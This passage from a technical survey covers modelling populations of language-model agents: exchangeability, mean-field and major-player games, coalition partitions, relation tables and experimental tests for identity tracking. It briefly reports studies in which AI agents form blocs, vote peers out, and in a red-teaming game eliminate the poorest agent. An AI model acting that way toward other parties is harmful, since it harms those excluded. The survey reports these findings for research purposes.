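| The whole class | No useful limit | No useful limit |

The error can be much smaller than the bound. If 40 of a coalition's 50 members are in A, the error in the probability that two members are both in A is only 0.003. But Diaconis and Freedman give examples in which the error grows as fast as their bounds allow. *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025) restates one of them, in which an urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls and the error grows roughly linearly with the fraction of the urn sampled.

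When the sample is the whole group, the approximation can fail completely. Suppose that exactly one of N agents is the leader and that each is equally likely to have the role. These agents are exchangeable. If instead each agent independently became a leader with probability p, the probability of exactly one leader would be

Np(1 − p)^(N − 1)

This probability is largest at p = 1/N, where it is about 37% for large N. Mixing over different values of p cannot raise this maximum, so for large N every de Finetti mixture gives a probability of at most about 37% to an event that is certain. For the pair of agents who always choose differently, N = 2 and the maximum is 50%.

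The mixture is still accurate for a few agents. With p = 1/1,000, it gives a probability of one in a million that two named agents are both leaders, when the true probability is zero. For questions about the whole group, the modeller can draw from the urn without replacement, which is exact. The urn contains one ball marked "leader", so drawing all the balls always produces exactly one leader.

### Games with several populations

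The same division into classes works when agents pursue goals. In the multi-population games that Laurière describes, a player in population k moves according to a function

bₖ(x, a, μ¹, …, μᴷ)

where x is the player's state, a is its action and μ¹, …, μᴷ are the distributions of states in the K populations. Players can therefore respond differently to different populations, for example by imitating coalition members and ignoring everybody else. The equilibrium is like that of an ordinary mean field game, except that each population's strategy must be a best response to the paths of all K distributions.

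A modeller can also treat the population label as a fixed part of each player's state, which turns the model into an ordinary mean field game. Laurière points out that this is not exact for a finite game, because the number of players in each population is fixed. If each of 1,000 players instead had a 5% chance of being a coalition member, the number of members would have a standard deviation of about 7. The random variation in the coalition's share disappears as the population grows.

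The basic version assumes that players are selfish even within their own population. Laurière also describes *mean field type games*, in which the players in each group cooperate to minimise the group's average cost while the groups compete. In mixed-population models, players cooperate within some groups and act selfishly in others. These models fit a large coalition facing unorganised outsiders.

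As the number of populations grows, the table of how strongly each population affects the others can approach a *graphon*, a function W(u, v) that gives the strength of the interaction between the agents labelled u and v, where labels are numbers between 0 and 1. A model with K populations is the special case in which W is constant on each of K² blocks. The standard theory requires each agent to interact with a share of the population that does not shrink to zero as the population grows. An agent with five regular partners does not meet this condition, though Laurière cites extensions to sparser networks.

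### The coalition as a major player

If the coalition acts as one unit, the modeller can replace all its members with a single *major player* who faces many minor ones. In Laurière's version, the minor players and the major player move according to

dX = b(X, a, μ, X⁰, a⁰)dt + σdW

dX⁰ = b⁰(X⁰, a⁰, μ)dt + σ⁰dW⁰

A minor player has state X, action a and noise source W, and the major player has state X⁰, action a⁰ and a separate noise source W⁰. The major player's noise affects all the minor players, so it acts as common noise and makes the distribution μ of their states random. The modeller therefore works with the distribution of X given W⁰. The block that chose between A and B at random is a simple case, where X⁰ is the block's choice.

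A minor player takes μ as given, but the major player cannot, because changing its action can change μ even if the minor players keep the same strategy. Besides a Nash equilibrium among all the players, Laurière describes a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the major player commits to a strategy first and the minor players then reach an equilibrium among themselves.

A market in which a coalition of sellers faces many small sellers shows the difference. The coalition has no costs and sells a quantity q, and the small sellers together sell m. The price is 1 − q − m. Given their costs, the small sellers offer a total quantity equal to the price, so m = (1 − q)/2.

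| Equilibrium | Coalition sells | Small sellers sell | Price | Coalition's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.111 |
| Stackelberg | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.125 |

In the Nash equilibrium, the coalition chooses the best q for a fixed m. If it can commit first, it sells more because it knows that the small sellers will then sell less. A forecast for a coalition of AI sellers therefore depends on whether the small sellers can see its commitment before they choose. If the small sellers have several possible Nash equilibria among themselves, the forecast also depends on which one they play. Laurière's definition assumes the one that is best for the leader, here the coalition, but a modeller could instead assume the worst one.

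The theory of games with major players is less complete than the theory of ordinary mean field games. Laurière knows of no numerical method for major-minor games with general continuous states and continuous time. The model also treats the coalition as one decision-maker with one aim, so it cannot predict a split within the coalition or what any named member will do.

### Where the division into classes fails

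A class can be too small for the share of its members in state A to be predictable. Even if ten agents act independently and each is in A with probability 80%, that share has a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. The modeller can keep the equation for the large classes and calculate a probability for each possible count in the small one. With two states, a class of 50 has only 51 possible counts. If its members have the 1,365 memory states of the naming game, there are far too many combinations of counts to list, and the modeller would have to simulate the members individually.

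Splitting a population into more classes makes each class more uniform but also smaller. If every agent is its own class, any joint law is multi-exchangeable, because no class contains two agents to swap. Graham's theorem is then trivial, because the information it conditions on already includes every agent's state.

Coordination inside a class can also make the coupled equations wrong, because they require anonymity within each class. Suppose the coalition of 50 consists of 25 permanent pairs, matched at random, and each member copies only its partner. The population can still be multi-exchangeable, but an equation that assumes even mixing among the members is wrong for the same reason as in a whole population of permanent pairs. If all 50 members act together and the modeller knows about the coalition, the model with a major player is more suitable. A coalition hidden inside a larger class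 would make that class's share vary more than the equations predict.

Agents may also move between classes. This is harmless if they move at random, like the recruits in the equation for a growing block. But if member 7 leaves because member 12 broke a promise to it, a list of class shares won't include the reason.

Once the founder's successor was coordinating much of the work on the July 2026 message board, a modeller could have treated that agent as a major player. But the modeller could not have predicted from the number of agents in each class that one would take over, or which one it would be.

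## Exchangeability of relations and of coalition structures

Sorting agents into classes does not work when agents in the same class respond to different particular others. The modeller then has to describe the relations between agents, for example with an image matrix, which records what each agent thinks of each other agent. Such a matrix can still be symmetric under relabelling of the agents, even if every agent treats every other agent differently.

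### Renaming everyone at once

Orbanz and Roy (2013), in *Bayesian Models of Graphs, Arrays and Other Exchangeable Random Structures*, call a random table M *jointly exchangeable* if

(Mᵢⱼ) has the same law as (M_π(i)π(j))

for every permutation π. The same permutation applies to the rows and the columns, so each agent has one new name both as a judge and as the one judged.

Suppose that each of 1,000 agents picks one other agent at random and refuses to deal with it from then on. These agents track identities, but the table of who shuns whom is still jointly exchangeable, because renumbering the agents does not change the probability of any pattern of shunning. For example, agent 12 is as likely to shun agent 700 as agent 3 is to shun agent 41.

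A stronger condition, *separate exchangeability*, allows different permutations for rows and columns. It suits a table of users and the films they rate, but it usually fails for agents, because Mᵢⱼ and Mⱼᵢ concern the same two agents. If grudges tend to be mutual, permuting the rows alone would destroy that pattern.

Shuffling the labels makes any table jointly exchangeable, so joint exchangeability is no better evidence of anonymity than ordinary exchangeability is. It is useful because it has implications for the table's form.

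### The Aldous–Hoover representation

Aldous and Hoover found the counterpart of de Finetti's theorem for tables. In the version given by *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024), the entries of an infinite jointly exchangeable table behave as if

Mᵢⱼ = f(U, Uᵢ, Uⱼ, Uᵢⱼ)

where all the U's are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and Uᵢⱼ is the same number as Uⱼᵢ. For an image matrix, one can read the terms as follows:

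| Term | What it affects | Possible meaning |
|---|---|---|
| U | The whole table | The norm that this population happens to follow |
| Uᵢ | All opinions that agent i holds | Agent i judges strictly |
| Uⱼ | All opinions about agent j | Agent j often refuses to help |
| Uᵢⱼ | Only the opinions that i and j hold of each other | The two have fallen out |

The function f need not be symmetric in its two agents, so i may think well of j without j thinking well of i. A single number can encode several traits, for instance in alternate digits, so Uᵢ can determine both how strictly agent i judges and how often it helps.

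With public reputations, f depends on the observed agent and perhaps on U, but not on the observer. With private reputations, agent j's goodness is the average of f over everything except U and Uⱼ.

The representation gives the modeller something to estimate. For a table of ties that are either present or absent, f reduces to the graphon W(Uᵢ, Uⱼ), the probability of a tie between two agents. Orbanz and Roy also cite a theorem that any network can be approximated by k classes with an error of at most

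2/√(log k)

The error is the largest discrepancy in the number of ties between any two sets of agents, as a share of all possible ties. Guaranteeing an error of 0.1 would require log k to be 400, which means more than 10¹²⁰ classes. A handful would be enough for a population with a few real classes, but symmetry alone does not ensure that such classes exist.

The theorem also doesn't describe how the table changes over time. If the table is jointly exchangeable at every moment, there is a function f for every moment, but the theorem does not relate each function to the next. To model how reputations change, the modeller also needs the assessment rule and the pattern of agreement between observers. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* finds no available result that connects the representation to convergence of the predictions, even for predicting unseen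 entries of a fixed table.

### Why a few ties per agent vanish in the limit

The representation has a more serious limitation for identity tracking. If W is the graphon, the expected share of possible ties that exist is the average of W, which does not depend on the number of agents. If this average is positive, the average agent's number of ties grows in proportion to the population, and if it is zero, there are no ties. Orbanz and Roy state the general result that an exchangeable infinite graph is "either dense or empty".

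An agent that tracks five others has ties to 0.5% of a population of 1,000 and to 0.0005% of a population of a million. This share goes to zero as the population grows, so the limiting table of relations contains no ties. Similarly, if agents are randomly matched into permanent pairs, agents 1 and 2 are partners with probability 1/(N − 1), which also goes to zero. The limit therefore contains no partners, although every agent in the finite population has one.

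Mathematicians have tried to keep such ties by changing what has to be symmetric. *Sparse graphs using exchangeable random measures* (2014) represents the ties as random points in a plane and requires the random measure they form, rather than the table, to be symmetric. In *Boundedly exchangeable graphs*, Rinke and Weber (2026) scatter the agents over an unbounded space and let ties depend on the agents' locations. The whole network can then be sparse, while the part in any bounded region has an ordinary graphon.

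In one model, two agents have a tie if they are within a fixed distance of each other. The number of ties per agent follows a Poisson distribution, but this does not determine how often an agent's partners also have ties to each other. In a flat plane, two partners of the same agent have a tie about 59% of the time. Rinke and Weber prove that such ties are less common in hyperbolic space, even when the distribution of ties per agent is the same. A modeller who counts only each agent's partners would miss this difference, which affects the method that replaces the population equation in sparse networks.

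### One agent and its neighbourhood

*Local weak convergence for sparse networks of interacting processes* (Lacker, Ramanan and Wu, 2019) studies agents on a fixed network in which the average number of partners stays finite as the number of agents, N, grows. In the basic model, an agent's next state depends on its own state, on random noise and on the share of its partners in each state. Partners influence each other strongly and do not become independent, so the ordinary mean-field limit fails.

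Lacker and colleagues use a *local limit* instead. Many large random networks look like a tree around a typical agent, because the agent's partners have further partners and short loops are rare. Lacker and colleagues prove that if the network and the starting states converge in this local sense, so does the behaviour of the agents. Under a somewhat stronger form of convergence, the share of agents in each state also approaches a fixed value, the probability that the agent at the root of the limiting tree is in that state. The modeller can still predict the shares, but has to calculate them from a neighbourhood.

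The convention example shows how. Suppose that half of the agents start in A, independently of one another, and that agents never drop back to B. Each agent in A makes contacts at rate β, each time with one of its d partners at random. Let θ be the probability that one given partner has not yet contacted an agent that has been in B so far. An agent is still in B if it started there and none of its partners has contacted it, so the share of B is ½θᵈ. A partner is itself still in B with probability ½θᵈ⁻¹, because only its other d − 1 partners could have converted it. Partners in B make no contacts, so

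dθ/dt = −(β/d)·(θ − ½θᵈ⁻¹)

Starting from θ = 1, this gives the following shares of agents that still use B:

| Partners per agent | At time 3/β | At time 6/β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 25% |
| 2 | 11% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| Everybody (population equation) | 4.7% | 0.2% |

These figures get closer to the last row when each agent has more partners, but not when the population is larger. With five partners per agent, the population equation is already a fair approximation for this process.

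One equation is enough here because agents never return to B. If they did, an agent could convert a partner and return to B, and that partner could then convert it again, so the modeller would have to follow the agent and its partners together. Lacker and colleagues report that, on regular trees and certain random ones, self-contained "local equations" describe an agent and its neighbourhood. They derive these equations in companion papers.

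These equations depend on the ties forming a tree. If an agent's partners also deal with one another, as they do 59% of the time in the flat plane, their influences on the agent are not separate. The basic model also assumes that an agent responds to all its partners alike. Tit-for-tat with five partners would need an extra state for each tie, recording what the two agents last did to each other.

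### Many weak ties, fixed or changing

Between five partners and a whole population lies the case of many partners who each have a little influence. Jabin, Poyato and Soler (2021), in *Mean-field limit of non-exchangeable systems*, consider agents that move according to

dXᵢ/dt = Σⱼ wᵢⱼK(Xᵢ − Xⱼ)

where wᵢⱼ is the strength of agent j's influence on agent i, and K describes how the influence depends on their states. These ties are fixed. The proof requires the total influence on each agent, and the total influence that each agent has, to stay bounded as N grows. The strongest single tie must also go to zero.

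If each agent has about √N equally weighted partners, each tie has a weight of about 3% in a population of 1,000 and 0.1% in a population of a million, which satisfies the condition. If each agent instead has five partners weighted 20% each, the condition fails at any population size.

In the limit, Jabin and colleagues give each agent a position ξ between 0 and 1 that represents its role in the network, and write an equation for the distribution of states at each position. Agents become independent but not identical. If the total influence on every agent is the same and all starting states are drawn independently from one distribution, the ordinary population equation still holds without ξ.

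Ties that respond to behaviour make the problem harder. *Mean-field limits à la Tanaka and large deviations for particle systems* (2025) treats a simple rule in which a tie fades at rate λ and the current states of the two agents, x and y, add an amount ℓ(x, y) to it. At time t, the tie is then

w(t) = e^(−λt)·w(0) + ∫ e^(−λ(t−s))·ℓ(x(s), y(s)) ds

with the integral running from 0 to t. The tie is a fading record of everything that has happened between the two agents. Two pairs whose members are in the same states today can have different ties because their pasts differ, so an equation for the current states alone is not closed.

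*Mean-field limits for interacting particle systems on general adaptive dynamical networks* (Ayi, 2026) closes the equation by having it give, for any two identities, the joint distribution of the two agents' states and the tie between them. *Mean field limit of non-exchangeable interacting diffusions on co-evolutionary networks* (Cabrera-Nyst and Poyato, 2026) instead lets each agent's motion depend on the whole histories of the others. *Mean field limit for interacting systems on co-evolving networks* (Throm, 2025) also obtains a limit with memory. Both approaches allow ties to change non-linearly.

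Cabrera-Nyst and Poyato require every starting tie in a population of N agents to be at most W/N for some constant W. Over a fixed period, their rule can strengthen a tie only up to another constant divided by N. An agent in a large population therefore cannot come to devote half of its attention to one partner.

Ryszewska (2026), in *The mean-field limit of non-exchangeable particle systems with non-conservative dynamics*, allows stronger starting ties, as long as the average agent's strongest tie goes to zero and the totals stay bounded. But the result covers only one rule, under which an agent's influence on all others grows or shrinks by the same factor, so a tie that starts at zero stays at zero. Such a shift resembles a change in an agent's general standing more than a quarrel between two agents.

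| Result | Do ties change? | Condition on ties | What the limit follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacker and colleagues | No | Finite average number of partners | An agent and its neighbourhood |
| Jabin and colleagues | No | Totals bounded, strongest tie goes to zero | States at each position in the network |
| Ayi | Yes | Each of order 1/N | Two identities, their states and their tie |
| Cabrera-Nyst and Poyato | Yes | Each starting tie at most W/N | Whole histories |
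| Ryszewska | Yes, by one rule | Totals bounded, average strongest starting tie goes to zero | States weighted by ties |

None of these results covers agents with a few strong ties that form and dissolve in response to what their partners do. Alisch and colleagues observed such ties among language-model agents. A modeller would probably have to simulate the agents in such a population individually.

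### Coalitions as random partitions

Coalitions are easier to describe than relations in general, because membership divides the agents into separate groups (a *partition*). Ten agents have 115,975 possible partitions, counting agents on their own as groups of one, but only 42 possible size profiles, such as 5 + 3 + 2. Twenty agents have about 52 trillion partitions and 627 size profiles.

A random partition is exchangeable if relabelling the agents does not change its law. All partitions with the same profile of group sizes are then equally probable, so one cannot predict anything about who is with whom beyond what follows from the profile. For example, ten agents can be divided into groups of five, three and two in 2,520 ways, so if this profile has a probability of 10%, each of these partitions has a probability of about 0.004%.

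Kingman's theorem, which *More Uses of Exchangeability* (2009) presents as an analogue of de Finetti's, describes all exchangeable partitions of an infinite population. Each has the same distribution as a partition produced by a procedure Kingman called a *paintbox*. The procedure starts with a random list of shares s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, with a sum of at most 1, and marks off separate intervals of these lengths between 0 and 1. Each agent then picks a random point. Agents whose points fall in the same interval form a coalition, and the rest, whose points fall outside all the intervals, are on their own.

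Two randomly chosen agents belong to the same coalition with probability Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is coalition i's share of the population. If two coalitions make up 30% and 20% of a very large population and everyone else is alone, this probability is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. If each coalition acts as a block and the blocks choose independently, the population's effective size is 1/0.13, or about eight agents.

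Small groups, like sparse ties, disappear in the limit. *Recent progress in coalescent theory* (2009) notes that the only finite groups in an infinite exchangeable partition are single agents. If a population of N agents consists entirely of coalitions of ten, the probability that two given agents are in the same coalition is 9/(N − 1). This tends to zero as N grows, so every agent is alone in the limit.

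### When sizes are enough

A *coagulation equation* keeps track of small coalitions by counting them. Let cₖ be the number of coalitions of size k, divided by N, and suppose that any two coalitions of sizes i and j merge at rate K(i, j)/N. In a large population,

dcₖ/dt = ½·Σ K(i, j)cᵢcⱼ − cₖ·Σ K(k, j)cⱼ

The first sum covers all sizes i and j that add up to k, and the factor ½ prevents double counting. The second sum covers all j and removes coalitions of size k that merge with others. The products again assume independence, here between the sizes of the coalitions that meet.

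The outcome depends heavily on K. Suppose everybody starts alone. If K = 2 for all sizes, the average coalition has 1 + t members at time t. If instead any member can bring about a merger, so that K(i, j) = ij, the average coalition has only two members at t = 1, but one coalition then starts to absorb a nonzero share of the population. By t = 2 it contains about 80% of all agents. The equation then needs an extra term for this giant coalition. Norris, in *Smoluchowski's coagulation equation*, derives the equation from a random process of mergers and shows that it can have more than one solution for some merger rates.

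Splits can be included in the same way. If K = 2 and each coalition breaks up into single agents at rate μ, the total number of coalitions per agent, c, follows

dc/dt = −c² + μ(1 − c)

For μ = 0.1, c settles at 0.27, so coalitions have 3.7 members on average. *A phase transition in excursions from infinity of the "fast" fragmentation-coalescence process* (2016) describes a general class of such processes, introduced by Berestycki, in which relabelling does not affect mergers or splits.

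### When it matters who is inside

The coalition sizes are enough only if relabelling leaves the rule for mergers and splits unchanged and the rule depends only on the current partition. Exchangeability of the partition at every moment is not sufficient.

Suppose that ten agents form two random coalitions of five, and that two agents, also chosen at random, have a feud. The coalitions try to merge once per unit of time on average, but every attempt fails if the feuding agents are on opposite sides. The coalitions therefore never merge in 5/9, or 56%, of cases. The partition is exchangeable throughout, because no agent's label makes a feud more likely. A modeller who knows only the coalitions' sizes might multiply the merger rate by 44% and wrongly predict that the coalitions will almost certainly merge eventually.

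If mergers depend on a few types of agents, extra labels can solve the problem. In Zeng and Rudzicz's bluffing game, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every alliance in one group of models. A modeller could count coalitions by their size and by how many members run on a given model. For coalitions of up to ten agents, this gives 65 categories instead of ten. These categories can't represent a feud between two particular agents, because the modeller has to know which coalition each is in.

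A coalition's history can matter even without feuds. Suppose that a coalition always splits back into the two groups that last merged to form it. This rule treats all labels alike, but a coalition of four may split into 2 + 2 or 3 + 1, depending on how it formed. The modeller can still write an equation by counting coalitions according to the pattern of their past mergers. There are 98 possible patterns for a coalition of 10 and 293,547 for a coalition of 20.

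## Measuring how much agents respond to particular others

A modeller who cannot list every grudge and alliance in a population can still measure how much of its behaviour depends on them. Psychologists studying who likes whom face the same problem. If John likes James, it may be because John likes everybody, because everybody likes James, or because of something particular to their relationship. In the late 1970s, David Kenny and Larry La Voie developed the *social relations model* to separate these explanations.

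### Actor, partner and pair

Let xᵢⱼ measure how agent i treats agent j, for example the share of their encounters in which i helps j. The model splits it into four parts:

xᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + gᵢⱼ

Here μ is the average over all pairs. The actor effect aᵢ is how agent i tends to treat everyone, the partner effect bⱼ is how everyone tends to treat agent j, and the pair effect gᵢⱼ is specific to how i treats j. The variance of the pair effects is the *relationship variance*. A modeller can represent actor and partner effects by adding variables to each agent's state, such as a persona or a public reputation. Pair effects need a table of relations, unless they depend only on which of a few classes each agent belongs to, as when agents favour others that run on the same model.

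Averages alone do not reveal pair effects. The following help rates, in percent, are invented:

| Helper | Helps 1 | Helps 2 | Helps 3 | Helps 4 | Average given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | – | 90 | 45 | 45 | 60 |
| Agent 2 | 90 | – | 45 | 45 | 60 |
| Agent 3 | 45 | 45 | – | 90 | 60 |
| Agent 4 | 45 | 45 | 90 | – | 60 |
| Average received | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

All actor and partner effects are zero, but the pair effects are +30 between friends and −15 otherwise. Compare this group with an even one, in which everybody helps everybody 60% of the time, and with a circle, in which agent 1 favours 2, 2 favours 3, 3 favours 4 and 4 favours 1, again at 90% and 45%. All three groups have the same averages. If the two agents in an encounter choose independently at these rates, the groups differ in how often both help:

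| Group | Typical size of a pair effect | Encounters in which both help |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 points | 36% |
| Friends | 21 points | 40.5% |
| Circle | 21 points | 33.75% |

The population equation predicts 0.6² = 36% for all three. Its error is the average of gᵢⱼgⱼᵢ, which is the covariance C between agents who meet. The modeller therefore needs to know how large the pair effects are and whether they are mutual.

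### Telling a pair effect from noise

With only one observation per pair, a pair effect can't be distinguished from chance variation. In an example from Kenny's *Mathematics of the SRM*, six people rate one another, and the average rating is 4.1. Person F gives ratings 1.9 points above average, and person E receives ratings 0.1 points above average, so we would expect F to give E about 6.1. F gave E a 9. The extra 2.9 points might reflect a special regard for E, or F might have answered differently on another day.

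Repeating the measurement adds a noise term that changes from one occasion t to the next:

xᵢⱼₜ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + gᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₜ

After subtracting the first three terms, the modeller is left with g + e₁ from the first occasion and g + e₂ from the second. If the noise is independent between occasions, the average product of the two is the variance of g. Without this step, the even group would also appear to have pair effects, because with ten encounters per pair, its observed help rates would vary by about 15 points by chance.

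Pair effects can also be mistaken for actor effects, because an agent's average over a few partners still includes part of its pair effects. In Kenny's example, the variance of the estimated actor effects is 1.77 with six people and 2.11 when he recalculates it for groups of four. Correcting for group size gives 1.31 in both cases.

Averaging over a long period can hide pair effects completely. Suppose every pair plays tit-for-tat and one member starts by refusing. The two then take turns helping each other forever, so every xᵢⱼ is 50% and every pair effect is zero, although each act depends entirely on what that partner did last. With language-model agents, an experimenter can avoid this by freezing all memories and asking each agent several times how it would treat each of the others, without storing the answers. For 20 agents and ten answers per ordered pair, this takes 3,800 queries.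 In the tit-for-tat population, agents would help half of their partners and refuse the other half, and repeated queries would confirm this.

### Changing the names in memory

The relationship variance shows that agents treat partners differently, but not that memory is the cause. To test whether it is, an experimenter can shuffle the names in an agent's memory and leave everything else unchanged. Suppose an agent remembers that agent 17 refused to help and that agents 23 and 31 helped. After the shuffle, it remembers that agent 31 refused and that agents 17 and 23 helped. One third of the remembered acts are refusals in both versions. If the agent is then more willing to help agent 17, it was using the name.

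Because language models answer with some randomness, the experimenter also has to rerun the agent with its original memory. In a second control, the experimenter renames everyone consistently in both the memory and the current encounter. If this changes behaviour, the names themselves carry associations.

Masking removes the names instead. In *SODE* (2026), each of five agents sees the history of its current match and counts of earlier actions with no names attached, but never learns who its partner is. The order of answers can also reveal identity, so the anonymised prompt in *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) lists an agent's own answer and its peers' answers in random order.

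Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, shuffled labels in groups of 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families. The agents had to elect a leader or vote peers out, and nothing rewarded them for siding with their own family. Del Giudice and colleagues looked for clusters of agents who adopted one another's votes and scored how well these clusters matched the labels, from about 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match:

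| What agents saw | Leader election | Voting peers out |
|---|---|---|
| No family labels | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True family labels | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled family labels | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |

When the labels were shuffled, the clusters matched the labels better than they matched the true families, so agents were not mainly recognising their own family's writing style. Using arbitrary colours as labels also produced clusters. But several agents shared each label, so a modeller could handle this effect with one class per label. Agents could tell individual senders apart in every condition, so the runs without family labels don't show how agents behave without names.

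Masking can also become less effective over repeated rounds. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) describes a game in which three agents contribute to a common fund, and a rule eliminates the poorest if the fund falls short. When GPT-5.1 agents played a single round, a poorest agent was eliminated in 81% of games if the rule's wording named the poorest as the victim, and in 22% if it did not. Over three rounds, the rate without that wording rose to 65%, because agents worked out the rule from the first elimination. "The poorest" is a role rather than an individual, but agents could similarly recognise a masked partner by its style or its moves. Experimenters should therefore check whether a model can guess the missing names from the remaining information.

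A change in behaviour after shuffling shows that agents use names. The population equation may still forecast the shares correctly if the agents only redirect their help. Shuffling can also make a memory contradictory, and agents may react to the contradictions. If nothing changes, the agents did not use names in that setting, but they might with a longer memory or higher stakes.

Changing the partners instead of the names tests whether average cooperation depends on keeping the same partner. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found that people cooperated considerably more with fixed partners than with shuffled ones, while most of the open-source models it tested either cooperated at a high rate in both conditions or cooperated more when partners changed. These averages can't rule out identity tracking, since a model might cooperate more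 with some fixed partners and less with others.

### Does the variance fall as 1/N?

The next test needs no access to the agents' memories. The experimenter runs populations of several sizes many times, records the share of A at the same time in each run and calculates its variance across runs. For independent agents, the variance falls as 1/N, while a coordinated block adds a part that does not shrink. If half of the agents choose A on average, the standard deviations, in percentage points, are:

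| Population | N = 50 | N = 200 | N = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 7.1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10% of agents act as one block | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Permanent pairs that share a choice | 10.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

This test needs large populations. With 50 runs, the estimated variance has a standard error of about 20%, and the block raises the variance by only 40% at N = 50. At N = 800, the block makes the variance about nine times as large.

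A variance that stops falling as the population grows shows that dependence persists, but doesn't identify its source. Common noise, such as a prompt change that reaches all agents, has the same effect as a block. So does chance, when it determines which of two conventions the population settles on.

Variance can fall as 1/N even when agents are in permanent pairs, so this scaling does not show that agents are anonymous. Under random matching, agents also meet the same partners less often as the population grows, so the variance may fall as 1/N only because they have fewer chances to use what they remember. To control for this, the experimenter can repeat the test while keeping the number of regular partners per agent fixed.

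### Forecasting runs the model has not seen

The most direct test of whether a forecast needs identities is to make it with and without them. The modeller fits one forecasting model on the population shares and another on the shares plus each agent's history with named partners, then compares their forecasts on runs not used to fit either model. A third model should be fitted on the same histories with the names shuffled, to show whether any improvement comes from the names or from the extra detail. If real names improve the forecast of individual acts but not of the shares, the population equation can stay as it is.

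Mi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MF-LLM*, presented at the NeurIPS conference, show how well an aggregate signal can work. They simulated how people on the Chinese platform Weibo react to news and rumours. One language model keeps a running summary m of the reactions so far, including the main opinions and emotions, and a second writes the next user's comment from the user's profile s and the summary:

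mₜ = μ(mₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ, mₜ)

Here μ and π are the two language models, and a stands for the comments. The data cover about 5,000 events with 100 to 1,000 users each. Mi and colleagues set aside 4,000 events for training and 1,000 for testing, though training had converged after 400. They compared the simulated and real comments on features such as sentiment and belief in a rumour, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

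| Information given to the simulated user (Qwen2-1.5B) | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Profile and topic | 0.97 |
| Also the most recent comments | 1.28 |
| Also the most popular comments | 1.29 |
| Profile, topic and summary, no fine-tuning | 0.65 |
| Profile, topic and summary, both models fine-tuned | 0.51 |

The last row is 47% below the first. This is the paper's headline result, but part of the gain comes from fine-tuning. In a separate comparison, a fine-tuned model without the summary scored 0.75, and the full system scored 0.48, which is 36% lower.

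The recent and popular comments in the baselines appeared without names, and no version received a user's past exchanges with particular others. The results show that a good summary is more useful than a handful of raw comments, but they don't show whether named histories would add anything. The users were also people, not AI agents, and the summary is free text, which can hold more than a list of shares.

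*Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the test with AI agents. In 2,560 runs, 48 language-model agents judged medical statements over ten rounds, after seeing a summary of their neighbours' beliefs. Savcisens and colleagues then fitted simple models to predict each agent's next belief. One model used only the agent's current belief. The others added the share of the population holding each belief, the share of the agent's neighbours holding each belief, or the neighbours' shares and the agent's identity. The model that used the agent's current belief and the population's shares closely reproduced the level of consensus in every scenario. In populations that mixed different language models, identity helped to predict individuals' final beliefs.

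"Identity" here means the agent's own role and underlying model, so the improvement reflects a lack of homogeneity rather than a lack of anonymity. The agents also saw only their neighbours' roles and beliefs, so they had little chance to treat any particular neighbour differently. The comparison with named partner histories is still missing.

### Formal tests of exchangeability

Statisticians can test exchangeability directly. In a *permutation test*, the modeller chooses a statistic T before seeing the data, such as the number of agents in A among the first 500 labels. The p-value is the share of all n! reorderings that give T at least its observed value:

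p = (1/n!) · Σ 1[T(reordered data) ≥ T(data)]

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this p-value is valid for any T. If the data are exchangeable, the p-value is 5% or less at most 5% of the time. It cannot fall below 1/n!, which is 4.2% for four agents. The choice of T still matters, because with some statistics the test cannot detect any departure from exchangeability. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) gives the extreme case of a constant T, for which the test never rejects. The share of A has the same problem here, because reordering the agents does not change it.

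*Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023) describes tests for data that arrive one observation at a time. A gambler bets against exchangeability in a game that is fair if the data are exchangeable, so large winnings are evidence against exchangeability. Such a test can check whether the order of acts in a log matters. A population that gradually adopts a convention would fail it even if the agents had no names.

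A population can pass any of these tests without being anonymous. Randomly matched permanent pairs are not anonymous, but their choices are exchangeable, so a valid test of exchangeability at the 5% level will reject at most 5% of the time, regardless of the statistic or the number of agents. A population can also fail without any agent tracking identities, because one agent with a stubborn persona can make an anonymous population fail. Similarly, the baseline in which Riedl shuffled guesses among agents could detect lasting roles, but not whether agents knew who held them.

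To test anonymity, the modeller can permute the experimental conditions instead of the agents. Suppose ten runs start from the same state, and the modeller randomly gives five of them real memories and the other five memories with shuffled names. If the names have no effect, the observed split of the results is one of 252 equally likely splits, so the p-value can be as low as 1/252, or about 0.4%. A good test statistic T is how much more often agents help those who helped them before than those who refused. The overall rate of cooperation is a worse choice because it may stay the same when agents redirect their help.
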